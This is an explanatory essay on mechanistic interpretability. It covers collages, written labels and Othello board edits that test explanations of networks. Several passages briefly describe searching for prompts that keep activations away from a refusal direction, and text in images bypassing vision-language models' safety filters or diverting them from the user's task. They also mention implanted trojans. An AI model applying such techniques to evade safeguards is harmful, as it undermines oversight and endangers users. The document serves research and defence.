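# Using Mechanistic Understanding to Construct Novel Inputs with Predicted Behavior

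## Explaining a network well enough to design an input for it

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behavior in terms of its internal parts and how they interact. Such an explanation can look convincing and still be wrong. One way to test it is to use it to predict how the network will respond to an input it has never processed, then build that input and run the network on it.

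In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used a mechanistic explanation to design an input for a small language model that completes Python code. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list sits inside another list. The researchers found that it tracks nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. This average does not distinguish a bracket that opens a list from a stray one in a comment, so they predicted that placing a comment with unmatched brackets before a flat list would make the model close the list twice, which it did.

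### The parts of a network

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to that sum to produce its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from earlier layers. Training sets the weights, not a programmer, so researchers have to work out afterwards how the network works.

Most recent work concerns transformers, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gives the stream after layer L as a plain sum (leaving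 out a rescaling step):

h_L = h_0 + (A_1 + M_1) + (A_2 + M_2) + … + (A_L + M_L)

Here h_0 is the starting vector, A_k is what the attention part of layer k adds, and M_k is what that layer's block of ordinary neurons adds. This form lets a researcher remove or replace one term and see what changes. But each term depends on the ones before it, so changing an early term also affects all the later ones.

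Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head scores the tokens up to that point, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and copies a weighted mix of information from those tokens. If the scores are about equal, the head takes an average, as happens in the bracket model.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers tend to look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. The further the activations point in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. Finding one direction does not rule out others for the same property. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, which a language model may represent in several layers and components at once. A circuit is the subset of components and connections that carries out a particular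 behavior, such as closing brackets.

Researchers also train probes, small classifiers that read a property off the activations. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal link to the output. Its success therefore shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

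To find out what the network uses, researchers change its activations in the middle of a run. There are three common ways to do this.

- Patching takes an activation from one run and inserts it into another. Sharkey and colleagues describe inserting activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the patched component carries what differs between the two prompts. The swap reveals nothing about what they share, for example that the answer is a city.
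- Ablation deletes an activation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. Gao and colleagues did this both ways round. Freezing everything outside a circuit at its average preserved performance on the task, and deleting only the circuit ruined it.
- Editing writes in a value of the researcher's own choosing, for instance by adding a feature's direction to the residual stream to see whether the output shifts to match.

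### Changing the input, changing the activations, and searching

All three interventions set some quantity inside the network to a new value. This can tell a researcher a great deal about which parts matter on the inputs tested. But real inputs might never produce the resulting internal state, and Sharkey and colleagues note that such perturbations can take a model off its training distribution and cause unusual behavior. An explanation that holds up under these interventions on one set of prompts may also fail on another. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which researchers identified a "refusal" feature on chat-formatted text, but it failed to generalize to ordinary web text.

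Changing the input does not modify the network, so the network computes every activation itself. Anyone who can send text or images to the model can repeat the test.

Many changed inputs, though, are made without any explanation of the network. An adversarial example is an input made to cause an error, and a standard way to make one is gradient descent. A program calculates how a tiny change to each part of the input would move the output towards a chosen error, makes the change that helps most, and repeats until the network makes that error. This requires access to the weights but no understanding of what they do. A successful search proves that the network has a weakness, but it cannot refute an explanation of the network because it didn't use one to make the input.

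Some methods use an interpretation of the network to set a goal and an optimizer to find an input that meets it. Sharkey and colleagues describe work on chat models in which one group found a direction in the activations that is causally important for refusing harmful requests, and another group used an optimizer to search for prompts that keep the activations away from that direction. Success supports the claim about the direction, but less than it might, because a search over many prompts can also find one that works for unrelated reasons.

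An input tests an explanation on new cases only if someone derived the input from that explanation. The designer must predict in advance which change will matter and what it will do. If the explanation is wrong, the network will most likely behave as usual. Intervening on the network is a different test, and the two can give conflicting results. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used attention patterns to forecast how small transformers would treat unfamiliar inputs. The forecasts were good, but ablation showed that some of the heads with these patterns worked against the behavior that their presence predicted.

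### Prediction and accommodation

In machine learning, "prediction" can mean a network's output for a given input (a label, a score, the next token). Lee and colleagues distinguish this from a scientist's prediction, which is a claim about what will happen under stated conditions. Constructing an input with predicted behavior requires the scientist's kind of prediction.

Philosophers contrast prediction with accommodation, in which a theorist builds a theory to fit a result already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) illustrates the difference with Patrick Maher's thought experiment. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results, and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down all hundred outcomes before the first flip, and the first 99 turn out right. Both predict heads on the hundredth flip, but it seems obvious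 that the person who wrote the list in advance deserves more trust. Someone guessing would get all 99 right with probability (1/2)^99, so even someone who initially thought it very unlikely that anyone could reliably predict coin flips should now suspect that this person has a method.

Not everyone accepts that a hypothesis gains special support from predicting a result in advance. John Stuart Mill thought that fulfilled predictions mostly impress the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has other grounds behind it, and that those grounds support it no matter when it was proposed. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, still find considerable disagreement among philosophers of science.

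The dispute is less damaging for neural networks than it sounds, because a researcher who has traced a mechanism through the weights and checked it by ablation has the sort of independent grounds that Keynes asked for. An advance prediction adds protection against two common faults described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: fudging, where the theorist bends the theory to fit an awkward result, and overfitting, where the theory follows the known data so closely that it also fits the noise. Both can easily happen in interpretability research. Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers who look at the inputs that activate a direction most strongly can often find a plausible meaning for it, even if they picked the direction arbitrarily.

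On this view, evidence is "use-novel" if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it, even if the fact was known for years. A failure that users had long complained about could therefore still count in favor of a circuit, provided that nobody used it to work out the circuit.

Another problem with honest accommodation is that old data can fit two explanations equally well. Lee and colleagues imagine a system that translates English into Spanish, where "the doctor" has to be either masculine or feminine. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron causes the masculine form. The neuron could be detecting either doctors or men, and only detecting doctors would amount to a bias about professions. The old data can't distinguish the two, but a sentence about a male nurse would show which one it detects.

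Li and colleagues built a real version of this puzzle with strings of parentheses. Write o(j) and c(j) for the number of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols of a string of length n. A counting rule accepts the string if o(n) = c(n). A nesting rule also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) at every j, so that nothing closes before it has opened. The string (()) passes both rules and (() fails both. The researchers trained networks only on strings where the rules agree, and every network was at least 99 percent accurate on new strings of that type. They then tested the networks on strings such as )( , which pass the counting rule but fail the nesting rule. Some networks followed counting and others followed nesting, a difference that more tests on the original type of string would not have revealed.

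### Predicting behavior in novel situations

In defining the field, Sharkey and colleagues say that understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. They argue that no finite set of behavioral tests can fully capture how a model behaves, because some behavior may appear only in circumstances that nobody foresaw. They write that accurate prediction in new scenarios is difficult, and "arguably impossible" without understanding the internals. Their examples are mostly about safety, such as predicting how users will get around safeguards, or when a model will show a bias or a trojan (behavior that someone has implanted to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger).

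"Arguably impossible" is probably too strong. People who test models from the outside do anticipate failures, often from experience with similar models. They struggle to tell how far a failure extends and to show that something will not happen. Behavioral tests can confirm that a capability is present, as Barez and colleagues put it, but cannot verify that it is absent. The strongest hope in *Open Problems* is to establish that a network contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave, or even to prove mathematically that its behavior stays within bounds. At the time of the review, researchers had proved, with great difficulty, bounds on the accuracy of a one-layer transformer on a synthetic task.

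The same review notes that a circuit can approximate a network well on average over a task but poorly on individual examples, so predictions about a single constructed input may fail. Lee and colleagues say interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and judge that none of four common families of methods currently meets all three standards. Probing comes closest in their table, with a "yes" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two.

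### Four questions to ask of a constructed input

How much a constructed input proves depends on how the researchers arrived at it and what they compared it with.

1. Was the input new? Almost any test sentence is new in the trivial sense that nobody has typed it before. The demanding sense is out-of-distribution: unlike the data on which the developers trained the network, or unlike the data from which the researchers built their explanation. A prompt can be perfectly ordinary for the network and still be of a type that the researchers never looked at while they were working out the circuit.

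2. Did anyone state the outcome beforehand? Readers often have to take this on trust. Circuit research runs through several rounds of guessing and experiment, and Sharkey and colleagues observe that papers rarely show the loop and present only the final description. It also matters how exact the prediction was. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe to the extent that a false hypothesis would be unlikely to pass it. "The model will do worse" is an easy test to pass, and naming the exact wrong answer is a much harder one.

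3. Did the input follow from the mechanism, and not from trial and error on outputs? If researchers try a hundred prompts and report the three that worked, the mechanism may have played no part. It is a good sign when the explanation also settles details that a person hunting for failures would have no reason to choose, such as where in the text the change has to go. Failures are harder to read than successes here. Mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, so a prediction can miss because the explanation is false, or because some other pathway that nobody had found produced the usual answer anyway.

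4. What did the researchers compare it with? A control input makes a similar change that, if the explanation is right, should have little or no effect. For the bracket model, a comment of the same length without any brackets would do. A behavioral baseline is what somebody could have found without looking inside at all, and stray brackets in a comment are something that a programmer might well try on a hunch. By the highest standard in *Open Problems*, interpretability tools should face fair comparison with relevant alternatives, on real tasks that nobody has picked to suit the tool. Sharkey and colleagues found such comparisons relatively uncommon, and in the ones that existed the tools had not been consistently useful.

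## Collages and written labels that mislead image classifiers

Some of the earliest inputs that researchers designed by looking inside a network were collages, photos with a second picture pasted in. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) made collages for InceptionV1, a network that sorts photos into the thousand classes of the ImageNet dataset. Pasting a small baseball into a photo of a grey whale changed the network's top answer to "great white shark".

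### From a map of activations to a baseball

The idea for the baseball came from a map of the network's activations. InceptionV1 applies the same neurons to every patch of an image, so each layer produces one vector of activations per patch. To make the map, which they call an activation atlas, the researchers

1. ran a million ImageNet photos through the network and kept the vector for one random patch of each photo;
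2. used a program to lay these vectors out on a flat surface, with similar ones close together;
3. divided the surface into a grid and averaged the vectors in each cell;
4. had an optimizer draw, for each cell, an image that would produce roughly that average vector.

The result is a sheet of small pictures, with animal heads in one region, water in another and lettering in a third. For each vector h, the researchers also estimated how much it raises the score s of a class c:

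attribution of h to c = h · ∂s_c/∂h

They multiplied each neuron's activation by the rate at which the class score grows with that activation, and added up the results. This is an approximation, except in the last layer before the output, where the scores depend linearly on the activations.

To see how the network tells two similar classes apart, researchers sorted the pictures by the difference in their attribution to the two classes. When they compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver", one picture on the scuba side showed something round, shiny and metallic, and the class it supported most was "steam locomotive". They concluded that the network was using its locomotive detector to recognize air tanks. If so, pasting a locomotive into a snorkeling photo should push the answer towards "scuba diver", and it did. The same kind of comparison led to the baseball collage. One detector seemed to respond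 both to red stitching on a white ball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Adding a small baseball to the whale photo changed the network's answer to a shark, but a larger one changed it to "baseball", which fits a detector whose strongest association is with baseballs.

Carter and colleagues tested ten patches for each class pair on 1,000 photos. The patches changed the classifier's answer to the intended class in about 2 in 5 photos. The rate rose to about half when the researchers chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size, though this adds a small search to the design. As a control, they pasted in random noise to check that the patches were not just covering up the evidence for the original class.

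These results are decent for pictures that people chose by eye. The researchers acknowledge, however, that many comparisons between classes reveal no such patch, that some of the pictures in the atlas have no effect when pasted, and that they tested only one network. Patches that an optimizer draws specifically to fool a network work far more reliably.

### Describing neurons with logical formulas

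Reading an atlas depends on a person recognizing an object, such as a locomotive, in a blurry picture. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) replaced this step with an automatic search for a description. They studied a ResNet-18 network trained to recognize scenes such as "corridor" or "swimming hole", using photos in which people had labeled the objects, parts and colors pixel by pixel.

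For each neuron, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5 percent. They then looked for a formula, built from the labels with AND, OR and NOT, that picked out the same regions. A formula's score is the area it shares with the neuron's regions divided by the total area the two cover together. The program starts with single labels, keeps the ten best, extends each with another label, keeps the ten best again, and repeats.

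With single labels the average score was 0.059, and with formulas of up to ten labels it was 0.099. That is a clear improvement, but it still means that a typical formula and its neuron share only about a tenth of their combined area. The formulas also describe only a neuron's highest activations, as La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, point out. In a sample of 128 neurons, Mu and Andreas judged that 31 percent responded to at least some unrelated things. (One proposed reason is superposition, where a network stores more features than it has neurons.)

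A neuron that responds to two different things can be used to design a collage that misleads the classifier. The neurons in this study sit just before the output, so each one adds its activation, times a fixed weight, to the score of every class. One neuron that raises the score for "clean room" (a dust-free laboratory) also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photo of a corridor should therefore activate the neuron and raise the "clean room" score. When this was tested, the network's classification changed from "corridor" to "clean room" fairly reliably wherever the igloo was placed, unless it was very small. A second collage added a cradle to a street scene to activate a neuron that detects vertical rails and produce "fire escape", but this worked less reliably.

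Another neuron supports "swimming hole" and has the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". When the researchers colored the water blue, the classifier's answer changed to "grotto". The formula predicts that "swimming hole" would lose support, but not that "grotto" would replace it.

The method also worked on a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. One of its neurons responds to the word "nobody" in the second sentence and favors the answer "contradiction". Mu and Andreas kept the first sentence, "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen", and changed the second from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". Someone else might also be cooking, so the correct answer is now "neutral", but the model answered "contradiction". For both models, Mu and Andreas give single examples and no success rate, so it is hard to know how often a formula leads to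 a working attack.

### Written labels

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which has an image part and a text part trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions. Goh, Olah and colleagues found in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) that many neurons in the image part respond to both a thing and its written name. One neuron responds to photos of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and an image of the word "spider". OpenAI describes another, neuron 1330, that responds to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs.

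If the same neuron responds to an object and to its written name, then writing that name on a photo should have some of the effect of adding the object. The researchers first tested this by hand, sticking wrong labels on household items, and the labels often changed the classification. To measure how often, they added a piece of text to 1,000 ImageNet photos, using the same font and the same eight positions each time. A probe on CLIP's activations then assigned each photo to an ImageNet class. Before the text was added, the probe classified 74.2 percent of the photos correctly. An attack counted as successful if the probe's top answer changed to the intended class, and photos that already had that answer did not count.

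| Intended class | Text on the photo | Where the text came from | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | A neuron | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | A search through class names | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | A neuron | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | Three dollar signs | A neuron | 36.4% |

The best attack succeeded 97 percent of the time while changing about 7 percent of the pixels. Even the lowest rate in the table is informative, because covering part of a dog with arbitrary writing would be unlikely to make "piggy bank" the top answer in a third of photos.

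*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes two ways of finding the texts. The researchers found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking through the neurons for ones that seemed sensitive to particular writing. They found "shark", "pizza", "iPod", "rifle", "radio" and "library" with a program that tried short class names and kept those that worked. Inspecting neurons did not produce consistently stronger attacks than the search, but it did produce texts that are not class names, which a search through class names would miss. A search through a whole dictionary would probably have found "trash" as well.

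The general idea of the attack may not have needed the neurons. According to the list of contributions in Goh and colleagues, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks after the team discovered that it used text to classify images. Anyone who knows that a classifier responds to writing might think of putting a false label on an apple. The neurons explain why the attack works, and the team used them to choose some of the less obvious words.

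### Letting a program find the patch

Stephen Casper and others later automated more and more of the process. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021), Casper, Nadeau and colleagues started with an optimizer instead of a map. Ordinary adversarial examples tend to look like noise, so to get something a person could describe, they used the optimizer to adjust the internal activations of an image generator until the generator produced a patch that fooled the classifier. The same patch had to work on many photos of a class and at many positions, so it could not depend on the details of one photo.

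The patches that made the classifier label bees as flies contained colored circles. The researchers guessed that adding colorful balls to a photo of a bee would have the same effect, so they looked for a natural object with colorful balls. When they pasted a traffic light into a photo of a bee, the classifier went from 55 percent confidence in "bee" to 97 percent confidence in "fly".

A person still had to look at the patches, form a hypothesis and find an object, and the object had to work without further optimization. But the hypothesis is only that the network associates two things, and doesn't specify which parts are responsible. The researchers also allowed themselves up to ten natural pictures per attack and, for each attack, showed the six of the fifty photos on which it worked best.

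A year later, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, removed the need for a person. Their program, SNAFUE, first makes artificial patches as before. It then compares the activations these patches cause in a late layer of the classifier with those caused by 265,457 natural pictures, and keeps the 300 pictures with the most similar activations. It leaves out pictures that the classifier already associates with the intended class. Finally, it pastes the 300 into photos and keeps the ten that most raise the classifier's confidence in the intended class.

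SNAFUE found working patches for all nine earlier ImageNet collages that the researchers knew of, including three from the activation atlas, and most of the patches showed things similar to what people had picked. The researchers then ran it on 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes. Of the 50,000 natural patches it chose, 6.9 percent fooled the classifier on at least half of the photos, compared with 10.4 percent of equally screened patches cut from photos of the intended class itself. The chosen patches did fairly well considering that they were supposed to show something else, but some got past the filter because they showed a near relative of the intended class. For example, patches showing African elephants made the classifier label hippopotamuses as Indian elephants.

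SNAFUE mostly failed when the classes were unrelated. The researchers were interested in cars that overlook pedestrians, so they tried to make an image classifier mistake clothing for traffic objects. Only one patch in 1,000 worked on at least half of the photos.

SNAFUE uses the network's activations to choose what to try, but no one has to understand the network before the collage is made, and a person interprets the patches only afterwards. The last step selects patches by their measured effect, and the researchers found that screening more pictures gave better attacks. SNAFUE is therefore a good way to find faults (the same group also used it to look for implanted trojans), but its successes are weak evidence for any particular explanation. The baseball is better evidence because Carter and colleagues had a reason to expect it to work before they pasted it in. However, SNAFUE found the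 same kinds of patches, so human understanding was not necessary to find them.

### Could the training data have suggested the same collages?

Someone might be able to design collages without examining the network's internals, by counting which objects appear together in the training photos. For example, photos of woks often contain noodles. Carter and colleagues pasted noodles into a photo of a frying pan to push the classification towards "wok", and they suspect the training set simply had more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles. The noodle patch was less effective than the baseball at lowering the score of the original class.

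This objection also applies to several other cases. Casper and colleagues attribute some of SNAFUE's discoveries to dataset bias, such as the finding that adding a young child to a photo of a tandem bicycle makes the classifier label it a tricycle. Mu and Andreas acknowledge that earlier researchers had already listed "nobody" among the words most strongly associated with "contradiction" in the sentence data. The neuron shows where the network stores an association that word counts had already revealed.

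The baseball and locomotive examples are different. Few photos of sharks probably contain baseballs, so counting the objects in shark photos would give no reason to try one. Baseballs and sharks share a visual feature, and the network happens to use one detector for both. Casper and colleagues give similar explanations for why black and white birds get classified as killer whales and red cars as fiddler crabs, but they only presume this and did not trace the detectors.

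The igloo collage is the best evidence that statistics about the training data can't predict all of these mistakes. Mu and Andreas tried their collages on four networks trained on the same collection of scene photos. Coloring the water blue produced "grotto" in many of them, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of bias in the data. The igloo produced "clean room" in the network whose neurons they had studied, but not across the others. Because the training data was the same for all four networks, no one could have used its statistics to predict which network would make the mistake.

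This answers the objection about the data, but not the broader one that testing from the outside would have been enough. Someone could paste every available picture into photos and record the classifier's output. With SNAFUE's 265,457 pictures and 50 photos of one class, that would take about 13 million runs, which is many but feasible for a small classifier. None of these studies compared its hand-designed collages with ones built from object counts or found by an equally long blind search. Looking inside the classifier therefore mainly helped the researchers see where to look. Carter and colleagues say that their atlas revealed the patches before they knew to look for them.

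### The attention heads that pick up text

Goh and colleagues showed which neurons respond to writing, but not how information about the writing reaches them. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) traced that route in newer, transformer-based versions of CLIP. These models cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. An extra token, the class token, collects information from the patches into a summary that the model uses to classify the image.

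The researchers trained probes on the class token at each layer to identify the printed word. The probes' accuracy was low in the early layers and rose abruptly in the second half of the network, whereas information about the object built up gradually. To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers printed text along the bottom of 10,000 photos and measured what share of each head's attention to the image went to that strip. The share was notably higher for a few heads, and the probes' accuracy jumped only after the layers containing those heads.

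The top-scoring head attended more to the image when the researchers had added text, but it also did so for some of the unaltered photos. The researchers looked at those photos and found watermarks and copyright tags, so the finding serves as a small test on new material.

They then forced each head to put a fixed share of its attention on the class token, leaving less for the image. The attack weakened as that share grew. They also went down the list switching heads off, and kept a head off only if this improved accuracy on attacked photos and lowered accuracy on normal ones by less than one percentage point. The final list of heads therefore depended partly on a search over outputs.

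In the smallest model, the procedure selected 8 of the 144 heads. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, printed labels cut accuracy from 74.4 to 46.9 percent, and switching off the eight heads raised it to 66.8 percent. The heads therefore account for most of the drop, and the rest of the labels' effect presumably reaches the output by other routes. The defense also worked on photos of real handwritten Post-it notes, where it raised a larger model's accuracy from 54.4 to 71.0 percent. In a CLIP model for diagnosing skin cancer, misleading labels lowered accuracy on one dataset from 84.1 to 62.1 percent, and the defense restored it to 81.4 percent.

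Without these heads, the models scored 8 to 30 percentage points lower on a word recognition test. The explanation predicts this loss of reading ability, but it is a drawback for anyone who needs the model to read.

However, a defense that doesn't use the model's internals worked better. Hufe and colleagues ran an ordinary text detector on the printed-label photos and blurred whatever it found. This beat switching off heads in all five model sizes, scoring 79.6 percent to 68.8 percent in one of them. Unlike switching off heads, which is done once, blurring has to be repeated for every image.

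The explanation also suggests a new kind of input, an image designed to draw more of these heads' attention to the writing so that the label has a stronger effect. The researchers mention this as a possible misuse but did not build such an image. It would be a more demanding test than another printed label, because researchers would have to use the explanation to predict which changes to the image attract the heads and which similar changes do not.

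Other work also tries to locate or control the problem inside the model. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to split activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) aims to find the smallest group of components that carries the misleading text, so that disabling it helps against attacks and does little harm otherwise. It assumes that such a small group exists, and the eight heads are only partial evidence for this.

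Written labels remain a problem for current vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,162 photos of real-world attacks, covering hundreds of kinds of object, to test how well these models resist them. Hufe and colleagues cite studies in which text inside an image bypassed vision-language models' safety filters or diverted the models from the user's task. Switching off a few attention heads may not be enough to protect these models, because many of them take in the tokens for individual patches as well as the class token, and the patch tokens can still carry information about the text.

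## Othello-GPT and moves on boards that cannot occur

When researchers paste a baseball into a photo, they can predict which class the network will choose but little else about its answer. Board games allow more exact predictions because the rules determine which moves are legal in every position, even positions that no game can reach. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used the rules of Othello to test a small transformer called Othello-GPT. They changed the color of one disc in the network's internal record of the board and checked whether the moves it then predicted were legal on the changed board. The predicted moves were usually legal, even when no sequence of legal moves could have produced that board.

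### Learning the game from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game, black against white, on an eight-by-eight board. Four discs fill the center squares at the start, and the players take turns adding one. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between itself and another disc of the player's color, and all the trapped discs then change color. A player with no legal move has to pass, and when neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

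Li and colleagues generated 20 million Othello games by picking legal moves at random, and trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move. Its input is the moves so far, written as a list of square names with one token per move. It never receives a picture of the board, the rules, or the fact that B4 is next to C4. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. Memorizing whole games could not explain this, because another copy trained without any games that start with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent.

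Other language models also learn to predict legal Othello moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model, including Llama-2 and Mistral, on the same games. When trained on all the random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1 percent of the time, but the error rate rose to between about 3 and 6 percent when the models had to produce two moves in a row.

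Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT's activations encode the state of the board by training probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20 percent of the squares wrong in every layer. Probes with one hidden layer of neurons got only 1.7 percent wrong in the best layer. The same type of probe got about 26 percent wrong on an untrained network, so the network had learned to encode the board during training. But these results don't show that it uses this information to choose moves.

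### Changing one disc

To find out, the researchers edited the board in the middle of a run:

1. They gave the network a partial game and took the activation vector x at the last move. Starting after the fourth layer worked best.
2. They chose a target board B′, which differs from the real board in the color of one disc.
3. They adjusted x by gradient descent until the probe read B′ from it.
4. They let the network compute the next layer, adjusted the result in the same way, and continued like this up to the last layer.
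5. They took the N moves that the network ranked highest, where N is the number of legal moves on B′, and compared them with those legal moves.

The adjustment in the third step is

x′ ← x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the board that the probe decodes from x, L is a loss that grows as p(x) gets further from B′, and α is the step size. This is the formula for training a probe, except that the probe's weights stay fixed and the activations change.

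The edit has to be repeated because attention heads in later layers still copy unedited information from the earlier moves. In one example, the researchers flipped the disc on C4, and the next layer flipped it back. The disc stayed flipped only after they repeated the edit in later layers. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, conclude more generally that a network may build and use a world model over several layers, so one layer can be enough for reading it but not for controlling it.

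A short game shows how the errors are counted. Black opens with E3 and white replies with D3. White now has discs on D3, D4 and D5, black has discs on E3, E4 and E5, and black can play C2, C3, C4, C5 or C6. Suppose an edit turns the disc on D3 black. C2 is no longer legal, because D3 was the only disc it would have captured. D6 becomes legal, because the white discs on D4 and D5 now lie between it and the black disc on D3. The legal moves on the edited board are therefore C3, C4, C5, C6 and D6. If the network's predictions are unaffected by the edit, its top five moves will contain two errors: they will still include C2, a false positive (predicted but illegal), and leave out D6, a false negative (legal but not predicted).

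The edited board in this example is also impossible. A board has six discs after exactly two moves, and at that point each side always has three. Here black has four and white has two.

Li and colleagues tested 1,000 cases with positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 with positions that it cannot. The average error was 0.12 for the reachable positions and 0.06 for the unreachable ones. Without the edit, the average errors against the same target boards would have been 2.68 and 2.59. Because the two lists of moves have the same length, every false positive comes with a false negative, so any imperfect case has at least two errors. At least 94 percent of the reachable cases and 97 percent of the unreachable ones must therefore have been perfect. The measure is a little lenient because it depends only on the ranking. A newly legal move can get a rather low probability and still count as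 correct if every illegal move gets a lower one.

### Mine, yours and empty

Li and colleagues concluded that the network stores the board in a nonlinear form, because their linear probes had failed. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the representation is linear. The network has the same task whether black or white is to move, and it represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A black disc is therefore "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe cannot reliably identify it as black. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes classify up to 99.6 percent of squares correctly, compared with 75 percent for black, white and empty.

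If this description is right, editing a disc should not require gradient descent. It should be enough to add the direction d for the desired state of that square to the residual stream at each layer:

x′ = x + αd

Nanda and colleagues tested this on 1,000 cases, and also used the "empty" direction to erase discs, which the earlier study had not tried.

| Edit | Study | Average errors with the edit | Without it |
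|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable position | Li and colleagues | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Flip a disc, unreachable position | Li and colleagues | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Flip a disc by adding a direction | Nanda and colleagues | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Erase a disc by adding a direction | Nanda and colleagues | 0.02 | 2.73 |

The simpler edits worked at least as well as the complicated ones. This is better evidence for the "mine and yours" code than the accuracy of the probes alone.

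The board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the correct set of legal moves sometimes appears in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, there are few empty squares and most of them are legal moves, so a cruder method may be enough. Edits still worked on late positions (0.112 errors compared with 1.988), and Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network contains several circuits for finding legal moves.

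### Deleting chess pieces

Random Othello games are unusually tidy training data, and earlier attempts to edit a network trained on human Othello games had gone poorly. So Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tried chess, for which far more human games are available. He trained transformers on the text of 16 million human games. He then found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square from the network's activations, leaving the text of the game unchanged.

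In 5,000 positions, 92.0 percent of the larger network's moves after the edit were legal on the board without the piece. Without the edit, only 40.5 percent were, mostly because the network kept moving the missing piece. Deleting a pawn on C2 also made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's output, which may partly explain why 8 percent of the moves were still illegal.

Any large enough disturbance might change a network's top move, so Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) added a control in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*. In their own chess network, adding a random vector of the same length as the edit left the top move unchanged 98.75 percent of the time. The edit changed the top move in all but 0.05 percent of cases, so its effect depends on its direction and not only its length. It also raised the average share of probability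 on moves that were legal without the piece from 41.0 percent to 88.8 percent. Edits based on sparse autoencoders, which were not trained on the positions of the pieces, barely raised that share.

### How far the edits can go

In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin retrained Othello-GPT on 5 million games and made bolder changes. In some examples, adding directions at a single layer was enough to flip two discs at once or place a disc on an empty square. But the directions for different squares can overlap. When Baldwin flipped the corner disc A1, the disc on B2 changed too, and the network gave a low probability to B4, which was a legal move on the board Baldwin had intended but not on the board the probe now showed.

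Baldwin also replaced the whole vector at one layer with a vector calculated from the board of a different game. This replacement discards everything that the probe does not capture. In about 28,000 tests, the error was lowest at layers 4 and 5, where the network could still separate legal from illegal moves fairly well.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, extended the edits by changing several discs at once in 1,000 test positions, and got almost no errors. They tried every combination of ten strengths for each position, which may make the result look better than it is. They also rejected target boards with disconnected groups of discs, which no game can produce, but this check does not exclude other impossible boards, such as the one with four black discs and two white ones. Chawla, Hall and Lovato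 (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained one network on several variants of Othello and found that probes for one variant could be used to edit the board for another.

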